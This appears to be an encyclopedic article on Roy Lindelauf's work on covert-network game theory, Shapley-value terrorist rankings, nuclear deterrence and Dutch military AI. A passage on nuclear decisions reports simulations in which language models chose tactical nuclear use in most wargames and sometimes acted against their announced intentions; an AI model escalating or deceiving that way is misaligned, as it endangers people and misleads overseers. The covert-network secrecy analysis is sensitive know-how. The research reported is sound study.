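# Roy Lindelauf on military AI and its responsible use in defence operations

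## Lindelauf's career and the mathematics of covert networks, to 2018

Roy Lindelauf is a Dutch mathematician and former military pilot who studies how armed forces use data science and artificial intelligence (AI). Lindelauf is professor of data science in military operations at the Netherlands Defence Academy, which educates Dutch military officers, and holds an endowed chair at Tilburg University. With various co-authors, Lindelauf has argued that a military can act irresponsibly by declining to use AI, and has tried to turn general principles of responsible use into rules for particular operations.

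Military AI includes weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, and software that sorts intelligence reports, plans supplies or predicts when a helicopter will need repair. Much of Lindelauf's work concerns decision support, meaning software that informs or advises the person making a decision. His earliest work of this kind ranked the members of terrorist networks so that an intelligence service with too few people could choose whom to watch. It was mathematics rather than AI in the present sense, but it already raised two questions that were later disputed in military AI: who chose the input numbers, and what an official may do to a person based on the results.

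### Career

Lindelauf flew Apache attack helicopters for the Royal Netherlands Air Force before turning to research. According to a profile by HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, he then took two master's degrees at Delft University of Technology, in aerospace engineering and, in 2006, in applied mathematics. He received a doctorate from Tilburg University in 2011 with the thesis *Design and Analysis of Covert Networks, Affiliations and Projects*.

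Lindelauf did the doctoral research while working in the defence organisation. The author's note to Lindelauf (2009), a Dutch article on network theory in counterinsurgency, lists both a post in military operational sciences at the Defence Academy and the affiliation with Tilburg's econometrics department. Lindelauf later helped set up the defence ministry's Data Science Centre of Excellence and now leads it. Lindelauf also became an expert member of GC REAIM, a global commission on responsible military AI.

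The Dutch defence ministry may fund Lindelauf's chair at Tilburg, which would affect how one reads his public views. According to Academic Jobs' *Rate My Professor Roy Lindelauf*, a page on a careers website, the ministry is subsidising the chair for five years from June 1, 2023. Tilburg University's profile of him names no funder, so the claim rests on one secondary source. If it is correct, the ministry pays for both of his chairs, since it already employs him at the academy. Either way, Lindelauf knows military operations at first hand and works for an organisation that is building up the tools under discussion.

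### Secrecy against communication

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In one branch, players act separately, and the analyst looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Cooperative game theory instead assigns a worth to each possible group and is used to calculate how much of that worth each member accounts for. Lindelauf's early work uses cooperative game theory, bargaining theory and graph theory, which treats a network as a set of points (here people) joined by lines (contacts).

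Lindelauf studied covert networks, groups whose members must communicate while avoiding discovery. Each extra contact helps the members coordinate but also gives investigators something to trace. In *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009) asked which pattern of contacts best balances coordination and secrecy. They wanted to know how such organisations are built because destabilising them first requires understanding their structure.

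The model needs a number for each side of the trade-off. For communication, take every pair of members and count the steps on the shortest route between them. Add these distances up, counting each pair once in each direction, and call the total T. In a network of n people the information measure is

I = n(n − 1) / T.

If everybody is in direct contact with everybody else, each distance is one step and I equals 1. Longer routes push it towards 0.

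Secrecy is the share of the network that investigators can expect to miss after they have found one member. It is the sum, over all members, of the chance that a given member is the one they find, multiplied by the fraction of the network that then stays hidden. In the simplest version every member runs the same risk, 1/n, and investigators discover each contact of the caught member independently with probability p. A member with d contacts therefore gives away 1 + pd people on average, the member included. With m contacts in the whole network, the secrecy measure comes to

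S = (n² − n − 2pm) / n²,

which is the form in *R/secrecy.R*, the code of a software package that implements the 2009 formulas.

A network's score is the product of I and S. The reason for multiplying them comes from bargaining theory, which is prominent in the discussion paper that preceded the article, *The Influence of Secrecy on the Communication Structure of Covert Networks* (2008). The bargain is between two imagined people who must agree on one network, one responsible for secrecy and the other for communication. The mathematician John Nash proposed that a fair bargain is the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains. (This Nash bargaining solution is different from the Nash equilibrium.) Multiplying also gives a score of zero to a network in which everybody can talk to everybody but one arrest exposes the whole group. If the measures were added, perfect communication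 could make up for having no secrecy.

In a complete network of five members, all ten possible contacts exist, so I is 1 and S is (20 − 20p)/25. In a five-member star, four members each know only the central fifth and reach one another in two steps. T is therefore 32, I is 20/32, or 0.625, and S is (20 − 8p)/25. A third useful case is the five-member ring, in which each member knows two neighbours.

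| Network of five | Contacts | Score at p = 0.2 | Score at p = 0.5 | Score at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Ring | 5 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Star | 4 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

The members should therefore all talk to each other when contacts are hard to trace, but go through one coordinator when a caught member would probably give away most of his contacts. Nasution and Elfida (2013), in *Terrorist Network*, restate the result as two lemmas for networks of any size. The complete graph is best for p up to one half, and the star is best from one half upwards. A structure in between, such as the ring, is never the single best choice. At exactly one half, the formulas give the same score to every network whose members are all within two steps of each other.

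At the start of an operation, it is reasonable to assume that every member is equally likely to be discovered, but later on a member with many contacts is more likely to attract attention. Lindelauf and his co-authors worked out a second version in which the risk rises with the number of contacts. A member with d contacts has a (d + 1)/(2m + n) chance of being found, and discovery exposes all of that member's contacts. With five members, the complete network now scores zero, because any arrest reveals everybody. The star scores 0.23, less than the ring's 0.27, because its coordinator is now a liability. For networks in general, Lindelauf and his colleagues found that the best structures under this version are reinforced rings (rings with some extra links) and wheels. When communication is measured by the worst-connected pair instead of the average, shapes like the sails of a windmill come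 close to the best. All of these resemble the cells of real clandestine organisations much more than a plain star does.

*On heterogeneous covert networks*, a follow-up, applied the framework to the network behind the 2002 Bali bombing, carried out by Jemaah Islamiyah, an Indonesian Islamist group affiliated with Al Qaeda. According to the abstract, the framework explains most aspects of the network. Nasution and Elfida describe a bomb-making team and a support team, each with contacts between all its members, and a command team that visited and coordinated both. The fit was imperfect because the original model treats all contacts alike, while some interactions carried more risk than others. Once the model allows for one especially risky contact, the best network keeps the two people involved as isolated as possible from the rest.

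Other cases count against the 2009 model. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) covers a study of the cells that attacked five places in Southeast Asia and Madrid. Those networks grew denser as the attack approached and did not seem to reorganise much for secrecy. One explanation is that a group that feels safe concentrates on the attack, and only a real threat of detection makes it rearrange contacts built up over years. If so, the 2009 model describes what a well-advised cell under pressure would do. It is a weaker guide to what a particular cell has done, even though one bombing fits it in retrospect.

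The recommended structure switches when p passes one half, but the analyst is not given the value of p. The documentation for *secrecy_graph*, the software package's function for computing these measures, notes that a reasonable value "may not be obvious".

### Who matters in a network

*Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption* (2009), a Tilburg discussion paper, found that networks which balance secrecy against information withstand the capture of highly connected members well, and offered this as an explanation for why global terrorist networks survive. The model therefore gives some reason to doubt the usual approach of going after the best-connected people.

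Standard network analysis has several measures of a person's importance, or centrality. Degree counts a person's contacts. Betweenness counts how often a person lies on the shortest route between two others, and closeness reflects how few steps separate a person from everybody else. All three use only the pattern of contacts, so a bomb-maker who keeps to himself scores low on each of them.

Lindelauf, Herbert Hamers and Bart Husslage proposed a replacement in *Cooperative game theoretic centrality analysis of terrorist networks* (2013). They treated the network as a cooperative game and ranked its members by their Shapley value, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. A player's Shapley value is the average amount the player adds to the group's worth by joining, over all orders in which the group can form.

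In a network of three people, A–B–C, B knows both of the others, but they do not know each other. A group is worth 1 if it has at least two members and they are connected, and 0 otherwise. The three can assemble in six orders, and each person's Shapley value is the share of those orders in which their arrival creates a connected group. In the order A, B, C, the group becomes connected when B joins A, so B contributes 1 and the others 0. In the order A, C, B, the first two are not connected until B arrives, so B again contributes 1. B is decisive in four of the six orders and has a value of 4/6, or 2/3. A is decisive only in the order B, A, C, and C only in the order B, C, A, so each has a value of 1/6. B has twice as many contacts as A but four times the Shapley value, because no group of two or more is connected without B.

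The advantage over standard centrality is that analysts can use whatever they know to set the worth of a group. The game for the 17-member Bali network used information about the relationships between members, while the game for the 19 hijackers of September 11, 2001, used information about the individuals. In both games, a group whose members were not all connected was worth nothing. *Math helps to find terrorists*, an article in Tilburg University's paper Univers, lists the kinds of personal data involved: attendance at certain meetings or places, participation in training camps, and degree of radicalisation, which the researchers inferred from sources such as suicide testaments.

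In the Bali case the top five were Samudra, Muklas, Feri, Azahari and Sarijo. *The Shapley group value* (2014), which extends the method from individuals to sets of people, found that the first four also make up the most valuable group of four. The three researchers told Univers that their method had highlighted suspects who seemed insignificant under existing methods. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015), which covers how to compute such rankings, also credits the 2013 study with "qualitatively better results" than standard measures. However, both networks and the roles of the people in them were known from investigations after the attacks. A ranking that agrees with what investigators later learned is encouraging, but this is a much easier test than picking out the right people before an attack, from a file in which most people are harmless.

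### Missing links and chosen weights

Two of the inputs are unreliable. Investigators do not know all the contacts in a network, and someone has to decide how much weight to give a training camp or a bank account. *Ranking Terrorists in Networks* (Husslage, Borm and colleagues, 2014), which Lindelauf co-wrote, tested both inputs on the September 11 network.

They first fixed a flaw in the 2013 games, which valued any disconnected group at zero. That makes little sense for a group of ten in which only one person is isolated, since the other nine can still do harm. In the new game, a disconnected group is worth as much as its most effective connected part. The value of a connected group of two or more is the sum of its members' individual weights, multiplied by the weight of the strongest contact inside the group.

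The line A–B–C shows how the weights work. Suppose that A has a weight of 4, perhaps for money and experience, that B and C have weights of 1 each, and that both contacts count as 1. A and B together are then worth 5, B and C are worth 2, all three are worth 6, and A and C without B are worth nothing. The Shapley values are about 3.2 for B, 2.2 for A and 0.7 for C. A now scores far higher than C, although their positions in the network are the same. B still scores highest, and would lead A by the same margin however large A's weight became, because A can achieve nothing in this game without B.

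The contacts between the hijackers came from a map of 33 links that the network analyst Valdis Krebs had drawn from public sources. The individual weights, from 1 to 4, came from the report of the American commission on the attacks. Mohamed Atta and Ziad Jarrah received a 4, Marwan al-Shehhi and Khalid al-Mihdhar a 3, Nawaf al-Hazmi a 2 and everybody else a 1. The resulting top five were Atta, Jarrah, al-Shehhi, al-Hazmi and Hani Hanjour. Four of these started with weights above 1, based on a report written with full knowledge of the attack, so their high ranks partly reflect those weights. Hanjour had a weight of only 1, and his position in the network alone put him ahead of al-Mihdhar, who had a 3.

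Lindelauf and his co-authors then tested how much the top five changed when the data were altered. In 1,000 simulations they added or removed up to four links at random. The top five stayed the same in half of the runs, and one person dropped out in another quarter. In a further 1,000 runs they gave four randomly chosen hijackers new weights between 1 and 4, and one person in the top five changed in almost three quarters of these. They scored each run with a penalty that was higher for larger changes. Replacing one person gives a penalty of at least 0.27, and a random ranking would average about 4.18. Nearly all the runs scored far below that average.

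The ranking was more sensitive to the weights of the contacts themselves. Raising one link at a time from 1 to 4 changed at most one person in the top five in half of the cases, but the rest varied more, and one case did worse than a random ranking. In that case, the link joined Satam Suqami and Wail al-Shehri, the two lowest-ranked hijackers, and raising it moved both into the top five. The formula multiplies a group's total weight by the weight of its strongest contact, so one link marked 4 quadruples the worth of every connected group that contains both people. An analyst who overrates one intercepted phone call could distort the ranking in the same way.

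Husslage and colleagues concluded that the ranking is robust to small changes in the data, which is a fair reading of the simulations if those changes are random. Gaps in real data are unlikely to be random, because investigators will tend to miss the contacts that members took most trouble to hide, and those may well belong to the people who matter most. Four links is also only about an eighth of this network, and no simulation left out a whole person. Comparison with a random ranking is a weak test, since an intelligence service would want to know whether the method beats an experienced analyst or a simple count of contacts.

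### Larger networks

Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute, because the number of possible groups doubles with each added member. Nineteen hijackers can form 524,288 groups, and the 69 people in Krebs's wider map of the September 11 network, which includes accomplices, can form about 590 billion billion. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* proves that the calculation for this type of game is "#P-hard", meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

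In 2018 Lindelauf and co-workers published a way to approximate the values from a random sample of the possible orders. Plain random sampling averages each member's contribution over the sampled orders, but a small sample can mislead if a member happens never to come last, or never first. The new method swaps members around in the sampled orders so that each occupies every position equally often. In tests on artificial games, where the exact answer was known, this cut the average error by almost 30 per cent. With 100 players and 5,000 sampled orders, the average error was still 11 per cent, against 16 per cent for plain random sampling.

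Computing 20,000 orders for the 69-person network took 11 minutes. Computing 500,000 took four hours and put the same ten people at the top. They included Atta and Hanjour, but also Zacarias Moussaoui, whom the American authorities had arrested before the attacks, and Djamal Beghal, who took no part in the hijackings. This calculation left out the individual weights that had distinguished the 2013 method. *Analysing ISIS Zerkani Network using the Shapley Value*, by Hamers, Lindelauf and Husslage, again used personal and relational data, this time for the network behind the attacks in Paris in November 2015 and Brussels in March 2016.

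### From a rank to a decision

Husslage and colleagues are fairly careful about the purpose of the rankings, which they present as decision support for dividing scarce surveillance. A rough ordering is useful for that purpose even when it is partly wrong. A service that can follow only five people out of 69 has to choose somehow, and a stated formula is easier to question than a hunch. A mistake wastes some surveillance and intrudes on somebody's privacy. If officials use the same list to choose whom to arrest or attack, a mistake does far more harm, and nothing in the mathematics would warn them.

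The Shapley value measures how much a person adds to the worth of groups, given a network that investigators drew and weights that analysts chose. A ranking by this value has a top five even if nobody on the list has done anything wrong. In the unweighted game, the middle person in the line A–B–C scores 2/3 whether B is the leader of the cell, a courier who knows little, or a landlord who rents rooms to A and C without knowing who they are.

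## Nuclear deterrence and data science in the Dutch forces, from 2020

In deterrence, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, whereas the methods for ranking terrorists assume a fixed network whose members do not react to being watched by an intelligence service. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Algorithmic Age* (2020), a chapter in the Defence Academy's annual review, Lindelauf defended game theory as a way of thinking about nuclear threats and predicted that algorithms based on it would be used in nuclear affairs.

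### The police and the smugglers

Lindelauf introduces the Nash equilibrium with the example of police on an island. Smugglers land drugs at site A, which takes two units of cargo, or site B, which takes one. The police can watch only one site at a time. In equilibrium, the police watch A one time in three, for instance by rolling a die, and seize an average of 2/3 of a unit per landing.

The police should watch A, the bigger site, only one time in three. This seems odd, but it follows if the police gain whatever they seize and the smugglers lose the same amount. Let p be the chance that the police watch A. The smugglers then lose 2p on average by landing at A and 1 − p by landing at B. They will use whichever site loses them less, so the police do best when the two losses are equal. That gives 2p = 1 − p, or p = 1/3, and an expected seizure of 2/3 at either site. If the police split their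 time evenly, the smugglers could always land at B and lose only 1/2 on average. By the same reasoning, the smugglers use A one time in three. Neither side gains by changing its odds alone, and neither knows where the other will be on a given night.

The answer depends on what the players want. Suppose the smugglers want to maximise the cargo that gets through and the police want to minimise it. A landing at A now brings in 2(1 − p) and a landing at B brings in p, so the police should watch A two times in three, which reverses the earlier advice even though the island and the sites are the same. In nuclear deterrence, the players' payoffs are much harder to establish.

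### Why simple deterrence games fail

A common model of a nuclear crisis is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each driver most wants to go straight while the other swerves, and the worst result is that neither swerves. If neither randomises, the game settles on one side giving way and the other exploiting it, which Lindelauf considers unrealistic. In the game, the players choose once, in advance, between two options and know each other's preferences exactly, whereas real crises develop in steps and each side has to guess what the other wants.

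The political scientists Stephen Quackenbush and Frank Zagare describe a game in which a challenger either accepts the status quo or makes a challenge, and the defender then concedes or fights. War is the worst outcome for both, so the defender would concede. The challenger foresees this and makes the challenge, so deterrence fails. This is the "paradox of deterrence", because it contradicts classical deterrence theory, which holds that relations between nuclear equals are stable. Lindelauf replies that changing the payoffs removes the paradox, so the fault lies in the modelling and not in decision theory. The numbers below are illustrative and run from 3 (best) to 1 (worst).

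| Outcome | Challenger | Defender who fears war most | Defender who would rather fight than concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| No challenge | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Challenge, then concession | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Challenge, then war | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A defender who sees war as the worst outcome concedes, so the challenger goes ahead. The other defender fights, which would give the challenger a payoff of 1 instead of 2, so there is no challenge. Lindelauf is right about the mathematics. However, the new payoffs resolve the paradox only for game theory, not for classical deterrence theory, because they drop the defining assumption of this branch of the classical theory, that war is the worst outcome for both sides. Zagare, in *Deterrence Theory, Then and Now*, blames the theory itself for "logical inconsistency". NSI's *Tri-polar Deterrence* explains that the theory assumes players are rational when others deter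 them and irrational when they deter others.

They also explain little on their own. An analyst who sees peace and concludes that the defender must have preferred nuclear war to a concession has only restated the observation. The payoffs need separate evidence, such as what a state has fought over before, and they should predict cases that the analyst did not use to choose them. For example, if a state prefers war to being conquered but not to losing a remote island, deterrence should protect its homeland but not the island.

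Games of incomplete information, which John Harsanyi developed in the 1960s, offer a better solution. Suppose the challenger does not know which of the two defenders it faces and believes there is a probability r that it is the one who would fight. With the numbers above, a challenge is worth 3 − 2r on average, so the challenger holds back if r is more than one half. If war is worth −100 to the challenger instead of 1, an r of about 1 per cent is enough, so even a small doubt about what the defender would do can keep the peace. Repeated games add the steps that chicken lacks, because players can reward or punish each other's earlier moves.

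Lindelauf's broader defence is that game theory prescribes what people should do rather than describing what they do. People reason badly under uncertainty, and explicit models can correct their reasoning. But if the opponent also reasons badly, a plan that assumes a perfectly rational opponent may be wrong. A deterrent threat depends on predicting how the other side will react, and a theory of what people should do is not enough to predict that alone.

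### Algorithms in nuclear affairs

Lindelauf expected game theory to enter nuclear affairs through software in three ways. Decision-support software would help analysts handle more data than they can read. It would also help them rank possible targets, and the Shapley value is one candidate method for this. Autonomous systems, such as Russia's nuclear-powered undersea drone, would have to cooperate or compete with other systems over long periods. Software would also be used to attack and defend nuclear infrastructure. Some of that infrastructure also serves conventional forces, so a cyberattack on it during a conventional war could cause nuclear escalation. Lindelauf concluded that rational deterrence theory should be an integral part of nuclear strategy.

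James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear weapons, is more pessimistic than Lindelauf. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises Johnson's argument that AI could undermine the careful signalling that stability depends on, because it shortens the time for decisions and its reasoning is opaque. Lindelauf also warned about speed, citing the stock market's flash crash of 2010, to which automated trading contributed. He and Johnson differ mainly over whether better theory can contain the danger.

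Neither had evidence of how AI systems behave in a nuclear crisis. Payne had three language models play opposing leaders in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. When one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. This fits Johnson's worry about time pressure, although the games with deadlines also had different scenarios.

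Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions about crises, and every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, though threats made up 8 to 22 per cent. Part of the gap comes from counting nuclear use per answer rather than per game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model that chose nuclear use in 2 per cent of independent decisions would do so at least once in a little over a quarter of games that long. The rest probably comes from the set-up, since Payne's models were in a contest they could lose.

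Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. The police in Lindelauf's example also vary their choices, but they use probabilities calculated to leave the smugglers nothing to exploit. Nothing suggests that the models' answers vary for a similar reason. The results do not refute the 2020 chapter, because Lindelauf had game-theoretic algorithms in mind rather than general-purpose language models, but they show that using software for the analysis does not necessarily make it consistent. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) adds that acting fast and without emotion, often considered a strength of AI, may be a weakness in a crisis.

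### The Data Science Centre of Excellence

Since then, much of Lindelauf's work has been building up data science within the Dutch forces. The Defence Academy and the office of the defence ministry's chief information officer set up the Data Science Centre of Excellence (DSCE), which develops courses for the academy's programmes and researches decision support, cybersecurity and the ethics of algorithms. In September 2023 Lindelauf announced that the centre would move into MindLabs, a building in Tilburg that it shares with university researchers and companies. IO+'s *MindLabs Tilburg welcomes Defense Academy as a new partner* quotes him as saying the move would put the researchers "in the middle of society", where they could work with others on questions such as the ethics of AI.

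The Data Science Centre of Excellence scheduled its first conference for 2 March 2026. The programme in *DSCE Conference* lists four doctoral students, two of whom study AI in decision support. One session was about when data models and dashboards improve a decision and when they hinder it. Lindelauf co-led another on the minimum requirements for responsible AI in operations.

### Rules from 770 variables

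In a 2022 article for the Dutch Ministry of Defence, Lindelauf described what such research might offer an intelligence service. In a fictitious country X, analysts have collected 770 social, political and economic variables over ten years. An algorithm turns them into rules about a terrorist group. An attack is very likely if the group has lost no more than four leaders and receives money from abroad, but unlikely within three months if it has internal divisions. An expert uses the rules to plan patrols and commissions a deepfake video in which the group's leaders seem to say things that set members against each other. Another algorithm scores 70,000 people and businesses connected with a port and lists 100 suspects. Special forces make arrests and find explosives.

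Lindelauf chose the story's happy ending, and two of its steps are doubtful. The first is the search for rules that predict attacks. With 770 variables there are about 296,000 possible pairs, so even if only one pair in a thousand seemed predictive by chance, analysts would have nearly 300 false rules. They would need to test the rules on data that had not been used to find them. The second is the use of a deepfake to divide the group. Even if divided groups attack less often, dividing a group may not prevent an attack, because it might produce a splinter group eager to prove itself.

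If a score wrongly flagged just 1 per cent of the 70,000, the list of suspects would include 700 innocent people and businesses. Lindelauf said the models already existed in academia, but questioned whether anyone should develop and use them without caveats. He pointed to research that builds privacy and transparency into algorithms.

### Privacy against performance

Job Timmermans and Lindelauf examined privacy in a chapter of *Towards a Data-Driven Military* (2023), edited by Pijpers, Voskuijl and Beeres. They plotted technical solutions on a graph of algorithm performance against privacy. Removing names is not enough to protect privacy. Netflix once released more than 100 million film ratings under random user numbers, and researchers soon showed how to identify people in the data. Another method, k-anonymity, makes each person's record indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. It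 fails if all k people have the same disease, because anyone who knows that a person is in the group then knows the diagnosis.

Timmermans and Lindelauf see more promise in differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the result. In the standard definition, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where the designer chooses ε. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1. To publish a count at that setting, a program would typically raise or lower it by a random amount, about ten people on average. This hardly matters in a count of 10,000, but it makes a count of three useless. A smaller ε gives more privacy but a less accurate answer.

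Differential privacy suits research on populations better than the search for suspects. It can protect the people whose records train a model, but not the person the model then scores, because the score is meant to single that person out. Scoring individuals, the hardest case for an intelligence service, therefore remains a question of law and oversight.

Timmermans and Lindelauf also mark on the graph the minimum privacy that a society will accept. They suggest that the Dutch defence ministry should normally meet a higher standard than Dutch society in general, but might accept a lower one when national security is under threat. China's and Russia's armed forces probably accept less privacy, and Timmermans and Lindelauf treat the difference as a loss of performance for the Netherlands. The positions on the graph are estimates, and the size of that loss is unknown. It may be small where the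 extra data are of little use.

The Dutch army misjudged the limit early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when its Land Information Manoeuvre Centre collected and analysed data on action groups. The press questioned whether this was legitimate, parliament debated it, and the defence minister ended the experiment, but by then the army had already collected the data.

### The 2023 strategy and its results

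The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Defensie Strategie Data Science en AI 2023-2027* lists five areas of application: unmanned autonomous systems, decision support and intelligence, logistics and predictive maintenance, business operations, and safety. Some uses already existed on a small scale, such as automatic maintenance planning in the air force and navy and image recognition in the army. By 2027 the ministry wants trained staff, systems that can share data between services and allies, and responsible use of AI in operations.

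The strategy describes several obstacles. It was unclear who owned the data and who was responsible for its quality. Units relied on local platforms because they lacked suitable technology. The ministry struggled to attract and keep specialists, and it had too few senior staff to guide young recruits. There was often no reliable way to bring experiments into daily use.

By 2026 the results on staff and IT were mixed. The DSCE has its own researchers and courses, but the Dutch Ministry of Defence reported in July 2025 that it was still developing a sovereign cloud service with Dutch companies.

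Oversight has moved more slowly. The strategy promised a framework for explainability and better supervision of algorithms. In the 2024–2025 parliamentary session, state secretary Tuinman called the government's public register of algorithms valuable for transparency, but said operational effectiveness mattered more at the time. In the following session, the Dutch Ministry of Defence told parliament it was still studying how to verify and validate military AI for safe use.

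The most visible result in decision support was a system from the American company Palantir. By mid-2026 the ministry depended on it, and members of parliament were asking about the company's access to secret data. State secretary Boswijk replied that all data stay under Dutch control in a private cloud, that Palantir's staff take no part in operations or exercises, and that they can see only metadata, such as catalogue information and usage statistics. Usage statistics can still be sensitive, since they may show what analysts are working on. Boswijk also described a controlled move to a European system, which the ministry had not yet completed.

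## The argument that not using AI is irresponsible, 2022 to 2024

In *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military*, Meerveld, Lindelauf and colleagues (2023) argued that ignoring AI may put soldiers and civilians at greater risk. Critics of military AI usually focus on the risks of using it. The six-page paper appeared online on 14 February 2023, in the week of the first REAIM summit. Meerveld and Lindelauf worked at the DSCE, and their co-authors, E. O. Postma and M. Postma, worked at Tilburg University.

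### Planning before an attack

Meerveld and colleagues start by complaining that the ethical debate had concentrated on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which choose and attack their own targets, and on the risk of nuclear escalation. King (2024) made a similar observation about LAWS in *Digital Targeting*. Meerveld and colleagues do not defend these weapons, and write that people generally consider them illegal and immoral. That overstates the agreement, since only about 30 countries had called for a ban by late 2022, according to Computer Weekly's *AI interview* with the political theorist Elke Schwarz.

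Their own subject is the long series of decisions that comes before an attack. The US Army's military decision-making process (MDMP) has seven steps:

1. The staff receives the mission.
2. The staff analyses the mission.
3. It develops possible courses of action.
4. It analyses each course, partly through wargames.
5. It compares the courses.
6. The commander approves one.
7. The staff writes and distributes the orders.

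Staff officers do much of this work by hand. They have too little time and more data than they can read, which makes them prone to bias. In groupthink, members of a team converge on a shared view without testing it. In anchoring, the first piece of evidence pulls later judgments towards it. Meerveld and colleagues give the example of aviators who receive a list of good battle positions for their helicopters and must then find the best ones. They may never look properly at the rest of the map.

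AI could help at many of these steps. Software can check evidence against several competing hypotheses, so that analysts do not look only for what confirms the one they favour. It can find objects in satellite images for target system analysis, which studies which parts of an enemy's system are most vulnerable and normally takes months. It can also summarise texts, play the adversary in a wargame and detect from sensor data that a planner is overloaded.

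The argument is that human limits lead to worse plans, which put people at risk, and that AI can relieve those limits. Meerveld and colleagues conclude that ignoring this capability would be irresponsible and unethical. Their title goes further by calling it irresponsible not to use AI. An army that studies a planning tool and rejects it as unreliable has not ignored AI, even though it has not used it. The argument therefore supports a duty to investigate AI, but a duty to use a particular tool would need evidence about that tool.

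Meerveld and colleagues also divide the debate into four quadrants.

| | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Highly complex tasks | Bias, limited time and capacity |
| Machines | Speed, large amounts of data, simulation | Built-in assumptions, bias from past data |

They found that the debate focused on the weaknesses of machines, and only at the last step of the process, when a weapon engages a target. They wanted it to cover all four quadrants at every step. The wider debate would still involve killing. Their examples include choosing weapons for targets and estimating collateral damage, and an error in either can kill civilians even if a person fires the weapon.

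### Planning a helicopter mission

Lindelauf, Herman Monsuur and Mark Voskuijl worked out a more detailed case in the Defence Academy's 2022 annual review, edited by Pijpers and colleagues. At the time, experienced aviators picked battle positions by hand, loadmasters calculated weight and balance with simple tools, and planners chose routes by looking at maps. These methods were slow and error-prone, especially for missions with several helicopters over defended territory.

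The proposed system uses the mission order, the available aircraft, digital terrain maps and intelligence about threats such as radars and anti-aircraft missiles. Planning starts with the number and type of helicopters and their weapons. The next steps are to distribute the load, calculate the fuel, select a battle position (or a landing zone if the mission is to deliver people or cargo) and then plan the route.

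The software represents the area as a network of waypoints. Each leg between two waypoints has a probability p that the enemy detects the helicopter. Planners estimate p by simulation, using what they know about the defences. The chance of completing a route undetected is the product of (1 − p) over its legs. Standard optimisation methods work with sums rather than products, so the program gives each leg a weight of −ln(1 − p) and finds the route with the lowest total, which is also the route with the best chance of staying undetected.

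Suppose a northern route has two legs with a 10 per cent risk of detection each, and a southern route has three legs with 5 per cent each. The program scores the routes at about 0.21 and 0.15 and picks the southern one because its score is lower, even though it has more legs. The chance of staying undetected is 81 per cent on the northern route and 86 per cent on the southern. The same calculation can identify which air-defence site is most worth destroying. If an attack removed all the risk from one northern leg, the chance of staying undetected on that route would rise to 90 per cent, making it the better choice.

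The waypoints are 15 seconds to five minutes of flight apart. A second optimisation works out the helicopter's position and speed between them, given the wind and the limits of its engine and airframe. Lindelauf, Monsuur and Voskuijl recommend fairly simple flight models for this. The detailed models in training simulators are mostly manufacturers' proprietary products and hard to connect to other software.

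The output is a set of optimised plans. The user selects the most appropriate one, which pilots can then rehearse in a simulator if there is time. The crew still has to decide, for example, how much extra flying time a safer route is worth. It also has to notice what the calculation leaves out. The calculated risk of a leg doesn't include missile launchers that nobody has found. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that detection on one leg is independent of detection on the next, which is doubtful if one radar covers both.

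A planning program can leave out moral considerations. The three researchers mention that the best formation of unmanned aircraft may use one of them as a decoy, and that pilots are less likely to fly such a formation. A program that counts only mission success would not account for this difference. The researchers' stated aims for the route are survivability, mission effectiveness, flight time and fuel, so planners would have to add civilian risk as a criterion themselves.

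The case shows how software could do slow calculations for planners without taking over the decision, but it does not show that the resulting plans are better. Lindelauf and his co-authors only conjectured that tests in a simulated environment could prove the added value.

### Too much information

Tess Horlings, Lindelauf and Sebastiaan Rietjens examined the problem of excess data in another chapter of the same volume. They say information overload occurs when the need to process information exceeds the capacity to do so. As information load increases, decision accuracy rises to a peak and then falls, forming an upside-down U. Better processing should raise the peak and move it to the right, so that an organisation can use more information before accuracy falls.

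People, practices and tools determine where the peak lies. Analysts and their managers need enough statistical knowledge to interpret results. The organisation has to know what data it holds and how reliable the sources are. Software can filter reports or suggest alternative hypotheses, but it fails if the organisation has misdiagnosed the problem or if the analysts do not trust it. The chapter reviews other people's research, and its curve is a sketch that is not based on measurements. Horlings and her co-authors point out that most of the AI uses they discuss were not yet in operation.

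An AI tool can also overload its users. In 2025, the US Air Force ran an experiment called DASH 2, in which software proposed ways to attack targets. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. An officer who spent a minute on each solution would need about five hours to check the roughly 300 for each problem. Some of the plans would not have worked, Breaking Defense (2025) reported, so they had to be checked. Unless the software also ranks its proposals reliably, officers will have too many plans to review instead of too much data.

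### Counting risks and opportunities

Meerveld and Lindelauf returned to the debate in *Data Science in Military Decision-Making* (2024). In February 2022 they searched for English-language, peer-reviewed articles published since 2010 and kept 158, including 77 on military subjects, from 46 journals. They judged whether each article focused on the opportunities of data science or on its risks.

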